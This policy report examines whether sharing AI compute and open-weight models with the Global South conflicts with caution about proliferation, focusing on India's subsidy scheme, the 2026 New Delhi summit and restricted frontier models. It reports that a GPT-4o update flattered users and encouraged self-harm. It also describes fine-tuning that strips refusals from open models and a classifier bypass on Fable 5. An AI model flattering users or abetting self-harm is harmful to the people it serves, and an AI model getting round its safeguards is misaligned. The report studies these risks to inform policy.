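# Sharing AI computing power and open models with the Global South: does it conflict with caution about proliferation?

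## What each side argued before 2026

Many governments in the Global South want wider access to the computing power and models behind artificial intelligence (AI), an aim that the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi took up in February 2026. Researchers who study the most capable models warn that once a model has spread, anyone can misuse it and it cannot be recalled.

The Global South here means the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, which differ widely but share limited access to AI resources. Most of the arguments on both sides took shape between 2023 and 2025, before the summit. The people making them often treated at least three kinds of "access" as one: access to computing power, to models under a country's own control, and to models that anyone can download.

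### Compute, weights and sovereignty

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips called GPUs, and cloud companies price it by the GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour. Meta reported that training the largest version of Llama 2 (2023) took about 1.7 million GPU-hours. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) estimated the cost at between $1.7 million and $3.4 million. Running the finished model took two GPUs, which together rented for about $4 an hour. Universities and ministries that could never pay for the training, but also criminals, could therefore afford to run the model on a modest scale.

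A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. If the developer publishes them, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download, run and modify it, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a partner, and outsiders can use it only through a service run from those servers. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, distinguish open from closed models by whether the weights are published, because publishing them ends the developer's exclusive control over what people do with the model. There are also intermediate arrangements, such as releasing a model in stages or giving selected researchers deeper access.

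A sovereign model is one that a country builds or runs under its own control, and it may be open-weight or closed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recounts how the French company Mistral AI presents open weights as a route to French sovereignty in AI. Mistral has released open-weight models, but in early 2024 it kept its newest model, Mistral Large, closed.

Proliferation, a term from arms control, means the spread of dangerous capabilities to people or states that could not otherwise have had them. It can apply to compute as well as to models. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) notes that limits on compute can make it harder for malicious actors to build or modify large models, and concludes that anyone distributing significant amounts of compute should weigh the risks first. A cloud provider can cut off a customer who abuses its GPUs, but it cannot delete a model that someone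 has already downloaded.

### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

AI companies often say they are democratising AI, and Seger and colleagues distinguished four possible meanings of the claim. Democratising use means letting more people benefit from AI tools, through lower prices, simpler interfaces or, in some regions, a working internet connection. Democratising development means involving more people in designing and building AI. Their example is BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages and that more than 1,000 volunteers built over a year. Democratising profits means spreading the wealth that goes to the organisations that control advanced AI, for instance through taxation or a binding promise to donate windfall profits. Democratising governance means giving the people whom AI affects influence over decisions about who may use, build and share it.

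Wider use of AI does not by itself bring a share in its governance. Suppose a health ministry gains cheap access to a foreign company's model. The company still decides which requests the model will refuse, what the service costs and when it ends. Open weights would partly change this, since the ministry could keep and alter its own copy. Even so, Seger and colleagues judged in the open-sourcing paper that open release broadens participation most in AI development and least in governance. Influence passes mainly to developers and researchers, who are fairly similar in wealth, culture and geography, and the wider public gains little say over what companies build next.

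The four aims can also conflict. If the people affected would rather restrict a risky tool, democratic governance requires a restriction that reduces use and development, and *Democratising AI* gives governance precedence. The paper adds that a society can share a tool's benefits without sharing the tool. Few people need direct access to drug-discovery software, which chemists could also use to design toxins, but everyone can have the medicines. A country without its own laboratories would want some guarantee that the medicines will arrive. This reasoning is a problem for both camps, because a company that publishes or withholds a powerful model is deciding for everybody.

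### The case for caution

The argument for restricting some models starts from the claim that certain capabilities are dangerous. Seger and colleagues had in mind models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons or attack critical infrastructure. In 2023 they thought that existing models had arguably not reached that level, but advised developers to assume that the next generation might. By 2025 several developers had announced that their new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further tests would show the models had crossed a dangerous threshold, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of general-purpose AI. These developers added safeguards as a precaution.

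Another argument for caution is that developers cannot undo an open release. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* by comparing two OpenAI models. After outside testers found that an April 2025 update to the closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Defenders of openness do not dispute this. Kapoor and colleagues call open release irreversible, and Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI co-wrote, note that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one.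 That is a reason to wait when in doubt, though waiting denies the model to people who would have used it in the meantime.

Safeguards are the refusals that a developer trains into a model and the filters, monitoring and account bans around it. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a 2025 government overview, that users can remove safeguards from an open-weight model quickly and cheaply, and that no current method offers a hard guarantee against this. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

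The most promising defence is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. In joint work with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute found this more than ten times as effective against deliberate tampering as defences added after training. Results elsewhere are mixed, and Casper and colleagues doubt that filtering can separate knowledge of hacking from knowledge of how to defend against it. Closed models are also vulnerable. In November, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past safeguards about half the time. But the developer of a closed model can see some of those attempts, ban the account and fix the weakness.

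Finally, harm from open-weight models crosses borders. The models pass through many hands, often in several jurisdictions, so one country's decision to permit a release exposes every other country to the consequences. This matters a great deal for the Global South, where some governments would gain most from an open model but may have the least money for cyber-defence or disease surveillance. The evidence is also thinnest there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a gap in evidence on how AI risks vary between regions, particularly in fast-digitising parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America.

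Seger and colleagues conclude that open release has brought large net benefits for most software and AI so far, but that developers should hold back some highly capable models, at least at first. Much depends on whether openness helps attackers or defenders more. With ordinary software it tends to help defenders, because programmers can usually repair a flaw completely and send the repair out automatically. A flaw in an AI model is harder to find and repair, and nobody can make users install the safer version, so they tentatively conclude that openness will help attackers more.

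### The case for openness

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* draws the opposite lesson from the history of software, which is that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. It concedes that people can abuse open models but says the same is true of proprietary ones, and it calls openness "an antidote, not a poison". Its 1,821 signatories include the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, Pelonomi Moiloa of the South African company Lelapa AI, and people from Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, which have a commercial interest in open models.

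The cautious side grants their point about research most readily. Some work on how models function internally requires access to the weights. Casper and colleagues credit the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier, though academic groups still need enough compute to run it.

The larger theme is the concentration of power, which a 2024 essay from the London policy institute Chatham House treated as a fundamental AI risk in its own right, one that safety discussions tend to leave out. Chatham House pointed out that buyers of AI services pay one of a few providers and, indirectly, an even smaller number of cloud companies. For most of the Global South those companies are foreign, so a change of price, policy or government abroad could interrupt a service at home. An open-weight model running on local machines would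 keep working. It also lets a hospital or bank process confidential records without sending them to the developer, an advantage that Kapoor and colleagues stress.

The argument's most concrete examples involve language. Large companies have little commercial reason to serve small language communities well, but open models let those communities do the work themselves. Besides BLOOM, Chatham House cites Polyglot-Ko, at the time the best language model for Korean, and Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation that uses open-source technology to preserve its language and keep control of the knowledge that goes with it. Tse and colleagues, writing in late 2026, still list support for local languages and a narrower digital divide among the benefits of open weights.

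Less of this follows from publishing weights alone than advocates sometimes imply. Kapoor and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to openness, think open models are unlikely to make the markets for chips and computing less concentrated. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024) adds that people need cloud infrastructure, technical training and language expertise to benefit from a downloaded model. It contrasts a hypothetical closed model from a transparently run charity that gives free support to users in low-income countries with an open model that has poor documentation and little ability outside English. On this view, subsidised compute complements open models, and a country with neither chips nor engineers gets little from weights.

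That paper came out of a meeting where people from both camps, including Seger and one of the Mozilla signatories, looked for common ground. They agreed that some future models might need to be restricted. They also agreed that they had no compelling evidence that any major company had released an open model it clearly should have kept closed, though they called this judgement "tentative at best". They still faced the practical problem of deciding which models to restrict.

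### Marginal risk and the gpt-oss study

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. A model that only repeats what a search engine would find has a low marginal risk, even if its answers look alarming. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing marginal risk: name the threat, describe the risk that exists without open models, describe the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, ask how easily society can defend against the added risk, and state the uncertainties. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six left steps incomplete. Their own preliminary assessment found a low marginal risk for automated searches for software flaws and a considerable one for sexual images made without consent. They acknowledge that the method does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot deal with threats that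 nobody has thought of.

In August 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI made the most direct attempt to measure the risks of open-weight models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss further until it almost never refused a harmful request, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of GPU time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

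The altered model stayed below o3 overall. It beat o3 by a single point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and trailed on the rest, while the two were about level in outside tests with the non-profit SecureBio. The extra training hardly helped in cybersecurity, and no model could break into the simulated networks without hints. The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had placed o3 below its "High" danger level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The altered gpt-oss was generally slightly stronger in biology than other open models. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capability already freely available, and OpenAI went ahead with it.

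The evidence is better than a count of refusals, the usual test until then, but it has weaknesses. The researchers did not give the rival open models the same hostile training, which overstates how much gpt-oss added to what open models could already do. They used little training data and simple tools, so the results may understate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. OpenAI was also assessing its own product.

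Even a good finding of this kind goes out of date, because it compares one model with those available in one summer. OpenAI was already treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology a month before the study appeared. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that the gap in cyber capabilities was four to seven months by August 2026.

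The baseline also moves with each open release. If every developer shows only that its model is slightly more dangerous than the last one released, a series of small increases can bring open models to a level of danger that nobody would have accepted all at once. Wallace and colleagues anticipated this and urged developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. They thought even small open models might one day reach "High", and that continued safe release would then probably require new ways to prevent harmful modification and broad investment in defences against biological and cyber threats.

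## India's subsidised computing and the February 2026 summit

India's largest investment in wider access to AI is in chips rather than finished models. In March 2024 the government approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.1 billion at ₹93 to the dollar), nearly half of it for compute. In *Democratising AI in India* (2026), a briefing from its Press Information Bureau (PIB), the government argued that access to computing power, data and models increasingly determines who can innovate, compete and govern, and that the cost of compute had confined AI development to a few large institutions.

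### How the scheme works

Private companies buy and run the GPUs, and the state pays part of the users' bills. NeGD (2025), the government's National e-Governance Division, says it invited companies to apply in August 2024. Nineteen did, and ten met the technical standard. Officials opened their price offers in January 2025. The lowest offer for each type of chip, known as the L1 price, became the reference rate. In a written reply to the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha (2025), the government put the average at ₹115.85 per GPU-hour, 42% below market prices.

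The general subsidy is up to 40%, which would reduce ₹115.85 to about ₹70. This probably explains the widely quoted price of ₹65. That figure is an average over very different chips. Intel's Gaudi 2 rents for ₹57.6 an hour before any subsidy, according to IndiaAI's *Price Calculator*. For Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training large models, PIB lists a lowest bid of ₹139, compared with a market price of ₹400.50.

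The terms are less clear for companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* relayed a report that the state covers all their computing costs. But the same article lists a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore for Sarvam AI, the start-up with the largest allocation, or 40% of its project's ₹246.71 crore cost. PIB's *India AI Stack* (2026) gives a third figure, up to 25% of compute costs through a mix of grants and equity. The equity may partly explain these differences, since Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reported that the state would receive a small share of Sarvam in return for subsidised compute.

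Applicants register on the IndiaAI Compute Portal with a government digital identity, and officials check their documents. Under IndiaAI's published rules, a researcher can qualify with 150 citations or a paper in a sufficiently prominent journal. A start-up needs official recognition, experience in AI, and either ₹5 million in annual revenue or ₹10 million in funding. Students, small firms and public bodies have their own criteria. Applicants then submit a proposal covering the technical approach, expected impact and hardware required. IndiaAI automatically approves requests for fewer than 5,000 GPU-hours, and a committee decides on larger ones each month. Successful applicants must start within 30 days and pay the provider whatever the subsidy does not cover.

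Most of the money goes to a handful of companies. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan (2026), in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, cite an analysis by the news site ThePrint of 304 approvals up to October 2026. Builders of foundation models had secured about 83% of the ₹1,275 crore committed, while researchers, students and fellows had secured 0.8%. Some researchers received a subsidy of just ₹18. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India defended concentration to the journalist Akshita Singh (2026), in *India's AI compute race*, arguing that frontier models reward scale, so spreading scarce GPUs thinly would achieve little. But that is an argument for industrial policy, and it fits poorly with the official language of democratisation.

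### GPUs onboarded, installed and used

The government's headline figure of more than 38,000 GPUs counts chips that providers have "onboarded", or committed to the scheme, and fewer are running. By June 2025 the government had approved 34,333 GPUs and providers had installed about 17,300, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*. In February 2026 the Takshashila Institution, the Bengaluru think tank that published *Democratising Compute in India* (2026), put the number in use at 15,114, with just over 300 users nearly a year after the portal opened.

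Demand was still weak in the autumn. A senior official quoted in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) said there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". Providers had therefore asked to sell GPU time to customers anywhere in the world at commercial rates, and the government agreed. The government also plans to buy five years of time in advance on the next 10,000 GPUs and hand it out as applications arrive.

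Official statistics do not show clearly how much of the computing is actually used. According to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (ANI, 2026), a minister told parliament in August that the 237 approved projects had together received 9.3 million GPU-hours. If that were the total, the ₹1,275 crore subsidy would come to more than ₹1,300 per GPU-hour, about ten times the hourly price of an H100. Either the count leaves out some of the model builders or it contains an error.

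The Takshashila Institution blames the low take-up on slow approvals. The users and consultants whom Akshita Singh interviewed had other complaints, including a seven-day limit on leases, which can interrupt a training run. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, said many of the chips are better suited to running models than to training them, and that India is shorter of good training data in its own languages than of hardware. The government also cut its spending estimate for the programme in 2025–26 from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore, according to the Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026). These critics think the scheme spreads too little computing power, and hardly any of them worry about proliferation.

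### What the subsidised chips could train

Whether they should worry depends on what the chips can produce. A company that obtained 1,000 H100s for 90 days would have 2.16 million GPU-hours, somewhat more than Meta used for the largest version of Llama 2, and on chips about three times as fast. The run would cost ₹14 crore at the average price of ₹65 per GPU-hour, but ₹30 crore (about $3.2 million) at the H100's own rate of ₹139. With a 40% subsidy, the company would pay ₹18 crore at the H100 rate.

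An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the number format usually used for training, and a well-managed run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 1,000 H100s would perform about 3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days (7.8 million seconds). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties, once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. The 90-day run would reach just under a third of that threshold.

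Sarvam's allocation is larger. At ₹139 per GPU-hour, its project cost of ₹246.71 crore would pay for 4,096 H100s for about 180 days. The table compares these runs with Grok 4, a frontier model of 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations. The largest training runs of 2026 were probably bigger.

| Use of compute | H100-hours | Operations at 40% utilisation | Relative to the EU threshold |
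|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for automatic approval | 5,000 | 7 × 10^21 | 0.0007 times |
| 1,000 H100s for 90 days | 2.16 million | 3 × 10^24 | 0.3 times |
| Sarvam's 4,096 H100s for 180 days | 17.7 million | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 times |
| Grok 4 (estimate) | about 350 million equivalent | 5 × 10^26 | 50 times |

Sarvam could thus have crossed the EU threshold in about 71 days if it had used every chip for a single run. In practice, developers use much of their compute for experiments, and Sarvam produced at least two models. No single applicant could carry out a frontier run. Even if all 38,000 onboarded GPUs were H100s in one cluster, they would take more than a year to match the compute used to train Grok 4, and they are a mixture of chips spread over more than a dozen companies.

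Developers can, however, obtain a capable model without training one from scratch. They can adapt a foreign open-weight model, as many Indian start-ups do, or train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Mittal (2026), in *Outlooks on Open-Source Innovation at the India AI Impact Summit 2026*, writes that Indian policymakers privately regard DeepSeek's models as a blueprint for distillation and as evidence that a country can build its own AI with limited resources. A cap on compute would do little to prevent developers from catching up in this way, and even less to stop someone from stripping the safeguards from a model that is already public, which takes little compute.

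### Vetting users, and the American chip rule

The portal checks who applicants are and whether they are competent, but these checks don't address misuse. To ensure security and proper use, IndiaAI says it relies on network address restrictions, multi-factor authentication, role-based access and regular audits. Most of these measures keep outsiders off the machines. Audits might catch an approved user doing something harmful, but IndiaAI's description of the process includes no screening for biological or cyber risks. The gap is widest for requests below 5,000 GPU-hours, which are approved automatically. An attempt to remove a model's safeguards would fit comfortably within that limit.

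Even so, the subsidy probably adds little risk. A criminal with a modest budget can rent an H100 commercially for a few dollars an hour, without the government identity and written proposal that the subsidy requires. The large allocations deserve more attention. In its study of gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker with millions of dollars' worth of GPU time, about what the 1,000-GPU example costs. A committee already reviews requests of that size, and it could ask model builders to test for dangerous capabilities before release without slowing down the hundreds of smaller users.

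Letting providers sell abroad creates a different problem, because foreign customers who pay commercial rates do not need a subsidy and have no reason to use the portal. The United States has begun to treat rented compute as a channel of proliferation. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. An Indian provider that wanted to rent its idle Nvidia chips to a large Chinese customer would now have to consider American law, even if Delhi had encouraged it to sell abroad.

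The rule may also affect countries that do not rent out chips. The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely. Moonshot publishes its weights, so developers in the Global South who build on free models would also wait longer for new ones, though the delay would be a benefit for people worried about misuse.

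### Sovereign models and their terms

By August 2026 the IndiaAI Mission had selected 20 proposals for national models, 12 for large models that handle several kinds of data and eight for small language models. The developers keep the intellectual property, according to ANI, and the Takshashila Institution notes that the compute scheme does not require recipients to share their models. Each developer therefore decides whether to make its model open.

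Mittal reports that Sarvam trained two language models on subsidised compute, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (individual weights), and released them under the Apache 2.0 licence. This licence is among the most permissive in use. It lets anyone in any country download, alter and sell the models, and it does not prohibit harmful uses. BharatGen, led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, is more of a public project. PIB says it is meant to produce models for research, start-ups and public bodies, ranging from billions to trillions of parameters. Public funding does not by itself entitle outsiders to the weights of BharatGen's models, or to those of the speech and video models from other companies in the programme.

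Sarvam's case shows how a compute subsidy can lead to a release that nobody can reverse. Takshashila Institution wants more such releases. It recommends giving users vouchers for private clouds and, in return, requiring them to publish the resulting models and datasets. That seems a fair exchange for public money when the result is a Tamil speech recogniser or a crop-disease classifier. But for a general-purpose model strong enough to help with cyberattacks, a blanket requirement would prevent the developer from withholding the weights. A publication rule could exempt models above a tested level of capability, though this would add more of the bureaucracy that Takshashila Institution objects to.

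In November 2026 Sarvam faced a dispute about what sovereignty means. Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) describes the company's new Token Factory, a service that runs Chinese as well as Indian models on GPUs in India. Critics asked why a company with state support was building a business on foreign models. The Hindi daily Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026) reports that the government denied any misuse of that support, which it said was for developing Indian models, and that Sarvam said the service ran on privately funded GPUs.

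Such a service has some merit from the standpoint of caution. The Chinese models are already free to download, so hosting them adds little to their spread, and a host can monitor its customers and cut them off. The service also lets users keep their data within India. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan are more worried about the hosts. They report that underground markets have begun selling records of prompts and answers taken from companies that run AI models, and that some of these records reveal passwords and the internal layout of banks' networks. They also report that India has no mature security standard for such companies.

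Relying on foreign hardware also raises doubts about sovereignty. At the summit, India and the United Arab Emirates agreed on a large AI supercomputer in India that will use Emirati money and American chips and follow Indian data rules. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, uses the deal to argue that full independence is unrealistic for most countries and that they should aim to manage their dependence. Under such a deal, a government can choose who handles its data but may still need another government's permission for its chips.

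### The New Delhi Declaration, the Charter and MAITRI

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi was the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, and the first in the Global South. According to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection from the research centre Carnegie India, the term "AI safety" appears 15 times in the Bletchley declaration, 14 times in the Seoul text and 6 times in the Paris text. The New Delhi text does not contain the word "safety".

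The organisers made the change because they wanted to shift attention from how a few companies build frontier models to how everyone else might use them, and feared that rules written around those companies' concerns would entrench their position. *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?* (Singh and Garg, 2026) describes the consultations behind the summit's work on shared resources, which Saurabh Garg, a senior Indian official, chaired. Participants from over 30 countries repeatedly raised the concentration of compute, the shortage of good data and their dependence on foreign platforms. The new emphasis also brought in more governments. Ninety countries, the European Union and the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development endorsed the declaration. The countries included China and Russia, as well as the United States and the United Kingdom, which had both refused to sign in Paris.

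That breadth came with weak commitments. In the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), the signatories recognise the importance of making "AI resources" more affordable and accessible, but they don't define the term. "AI resources" could include a GPU voucher, a dataset or the weights of a frontier model, which carry very different risks. The signatories also say that open-source applications can help AI spread "where appropriate". This qualification leaves room for restrictions, but the sentence is about applications and gives no test for when publishing a model's weights is appropriate.

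On security, the signatories recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that enable innovation. They also recognise a voluntary Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing tools and good practice. The declaration contains no rule on releasing dangerous models and does not mention biological or cyber misuse. For advocates of caution this is a serious omission, particularly as the UK had declined to sign the Paris statement partly because it did too little about national security. Singh and colleagues read the Delhi text more generously, as widening the subject from safety to security and public trust. Neither reading gives governments guidance on whether to permit a particular release.

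Thirteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Sarvam, separately promised to publish aggregated data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in underrepresented languages and cultures. Better testing could help close the regional gap in evidence about AI risks, since a model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in another language. The promises do not address the decision to publish model weights.

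Mittal reports that misuse remained a major concern about open models in the summit's public discussions, and that the spread of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could make the risks worse. Some speakers objected instead that enthusiasm for openness distracts from the talent, infrastructure and institutions that poorer countries lack. Many participants agreed on the value of open tools for testing models, such as benchmarks and software for finding weaknesses. These would let a country without a frontier laboratory check a model for itself, and sharing them is much less dangerous than sharing the weights of the most capable models.

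The summit's most direct statement on access is the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a framework for promoting access to basic AI resources, supporting innovation suited to local needs and strengthening AI "ecosystems", all within national laws. It is voluntary, so it doesn't require any country to supply chips or publish a model. The signatories of the summit's final declaration only "take note" of the Charter, which in United Nations usage signals neither approval nor disapproval, although the notes to Singh and Garg's conversation describe it as adopted there. Singh and colleagues count 25 countries and organisations that endorsed the Charter itself, little more than a quarter of the number that signed the declaration.

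MAITRI, the other product of Garg's working group, is meant to put the idea into practice by connecting governments, researchers and institutions with compute, data, models and expertise, so that each country doesn't have to start from scratch. Garg likens it to India's shared digital systems for identity and payments. The comparison holds for shared GPU time, because the operator can suspend a user who causes harm, but not for downloadable weights. MAITRI would need separate rules for admitting highly capable models if it ever offered them.

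## Who could use restricted frontier models, April to September 2026

The New Delhi agreements encouraged countries to share AI resources but gave no guidance on models that their developers considered too dangerous to publish. On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic introduced such a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and declined to sell it to the public. In *Project Glasswing* (2026) Anthropic reported that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it.

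### Letting defenders patch first

Anthropic expected similar capabilities to spread soon, possibly to developers who would not release them safely. If the people who maintain widely used software had the model first, they could fix flaws before attackers found them. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use. This is trusted access, in which only vetted users can work with a restricted model. It uses the preparation window, the time between a capability's appearance in closed models and in open-weight ones.

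The partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by late May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (May 2026). Verifying and fixing the flaws had become slower than finding them.

Countries outside the scheme benefited when partners fixed flaws in widely used software such as Linux or web browsers, because anyone in Lagos or Dhaka could install the update. But nobody in the scheme had a reason to examine a tax portal or payment system used by only one of these countries. Published fixes can also show attackers where the flaw was, which leaves organisations that update slowly more exposed than before.

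### India's admission to Glasswing

Indian companies asked for access within days. Bloomberg Law's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported that Razorpay, Pine Labs and One97 Communications (the parent of the payments company Paytm) wanted to use the model to test their own systems. The Indian government also opened talks with Anthropic, and Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman called the challenge from Mythos "unprecedented".

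The US government already had a say in who could use Mythos, although no export rule yet covered the model. When Anthropic proposed in the spring to give about 70 more organisations access, the White House objected, citing security and the supply of computing power (The Next Web, *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). In May, Rudra Chaudhuri of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, wrote in *Securing Access to Frontier AI* (2026) that the UK AI Security Institute was still the only non-American body with access. Chaudhuri expected American allies such as Japan, Germany and Australia to get it next, because many of them already had procedures for handling controlled technology. India, which is not a treaty ally, would have to negotiate new procedures.

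On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Outlook Business' *What is Anthropic's Mythos AI and What Does India's Access Mean?* (2026) lists 14 of the countries, citing the Financial Times: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. India is the only developing country among them. Adding the United States and Britain would bring the total to 16, which fits "more than 15", so India may well have been the only developing country admitted. However, Anthropic has not published a full list, and NDTV (2026) noted that it did not name the Indian organisations either.

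The selection favoured organisations whose systems serve very many people. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. India has many systems of that size, but the central bank of a country of ten million does not run one, even if it badly needs help. Some of the new partners sell or maintain software that governments around the world rely on, so the protection extends beyond the partners themselves. Anthropic had admitted about 200 organisations, but it thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

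### The export order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released its next model in two versions, Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of Glasswing partners and Claude Fable 5 for the general public. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking). People anywhere could use Fable for ordinary programming or research, while Anthropic withheld the model's most dangerous capabilities from them.

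Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both versions for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

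The government's letter cited national security without giving details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers used it to make the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic objected that the technique was narrow and the flaws minor. It argued that if governments recalled models for such findings, developers could hardly release any new ones.

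Anthropic's later tests support the objection. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reported that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the open-weight developer Moonshot. On this evidence, the bypass added almost no risk, and barring foreigners from Fable could not keep the capability from them. Nationality was also a crude test, since it excluded the security staff of an Indian hospital but not an American criminal.

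*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes one unsympathetic observer, the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who thought Anthropic had described its product as a weapon so often that a government had finally believed it. The order can also be defended as a precaution. Officials who hear of a bypass may not know for some time how far it reaches, and they can stop the use of a closed model while they find out. Advocates of caution value closed models because of this power, but a foreign customer who has built a service on the model sees it as a reason not to depend on the model.

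Access came back in stages. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also interrupted harmless programming work more often. On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to some American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

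Foreign Glasswing partners were still waiting for Mythos 5. Gupta (2026), in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*, wrote in July that the US government had kept its restrictions on the model. Anthropic said the controls had ended but that it was still coordinating wider access with the government. Under either account, an Indian applicant needed the US government's agreement in practice.

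### India's response

The shutdown came just as Indian businesses were committing to Claude. The Wire put India's share of Claude.ai use at 5.8%, second only to the United States, and Tata Consultancy Services, the country's largest software exporter, had just announced a partnership with Anthropic. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, raised the matter in Washington. "We can't have abrupt cut-offs," he said, according to *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (ANI, 2026). The Indian government said the United States had pledged continued access, according to *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands* (Seth, 2026). But the United States also told India that it wanted to release advanced models gradually and put restrictions in place before they spread widely. The pledge offers limited assurance, because the same government had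 imposed the June order with immediate effect.

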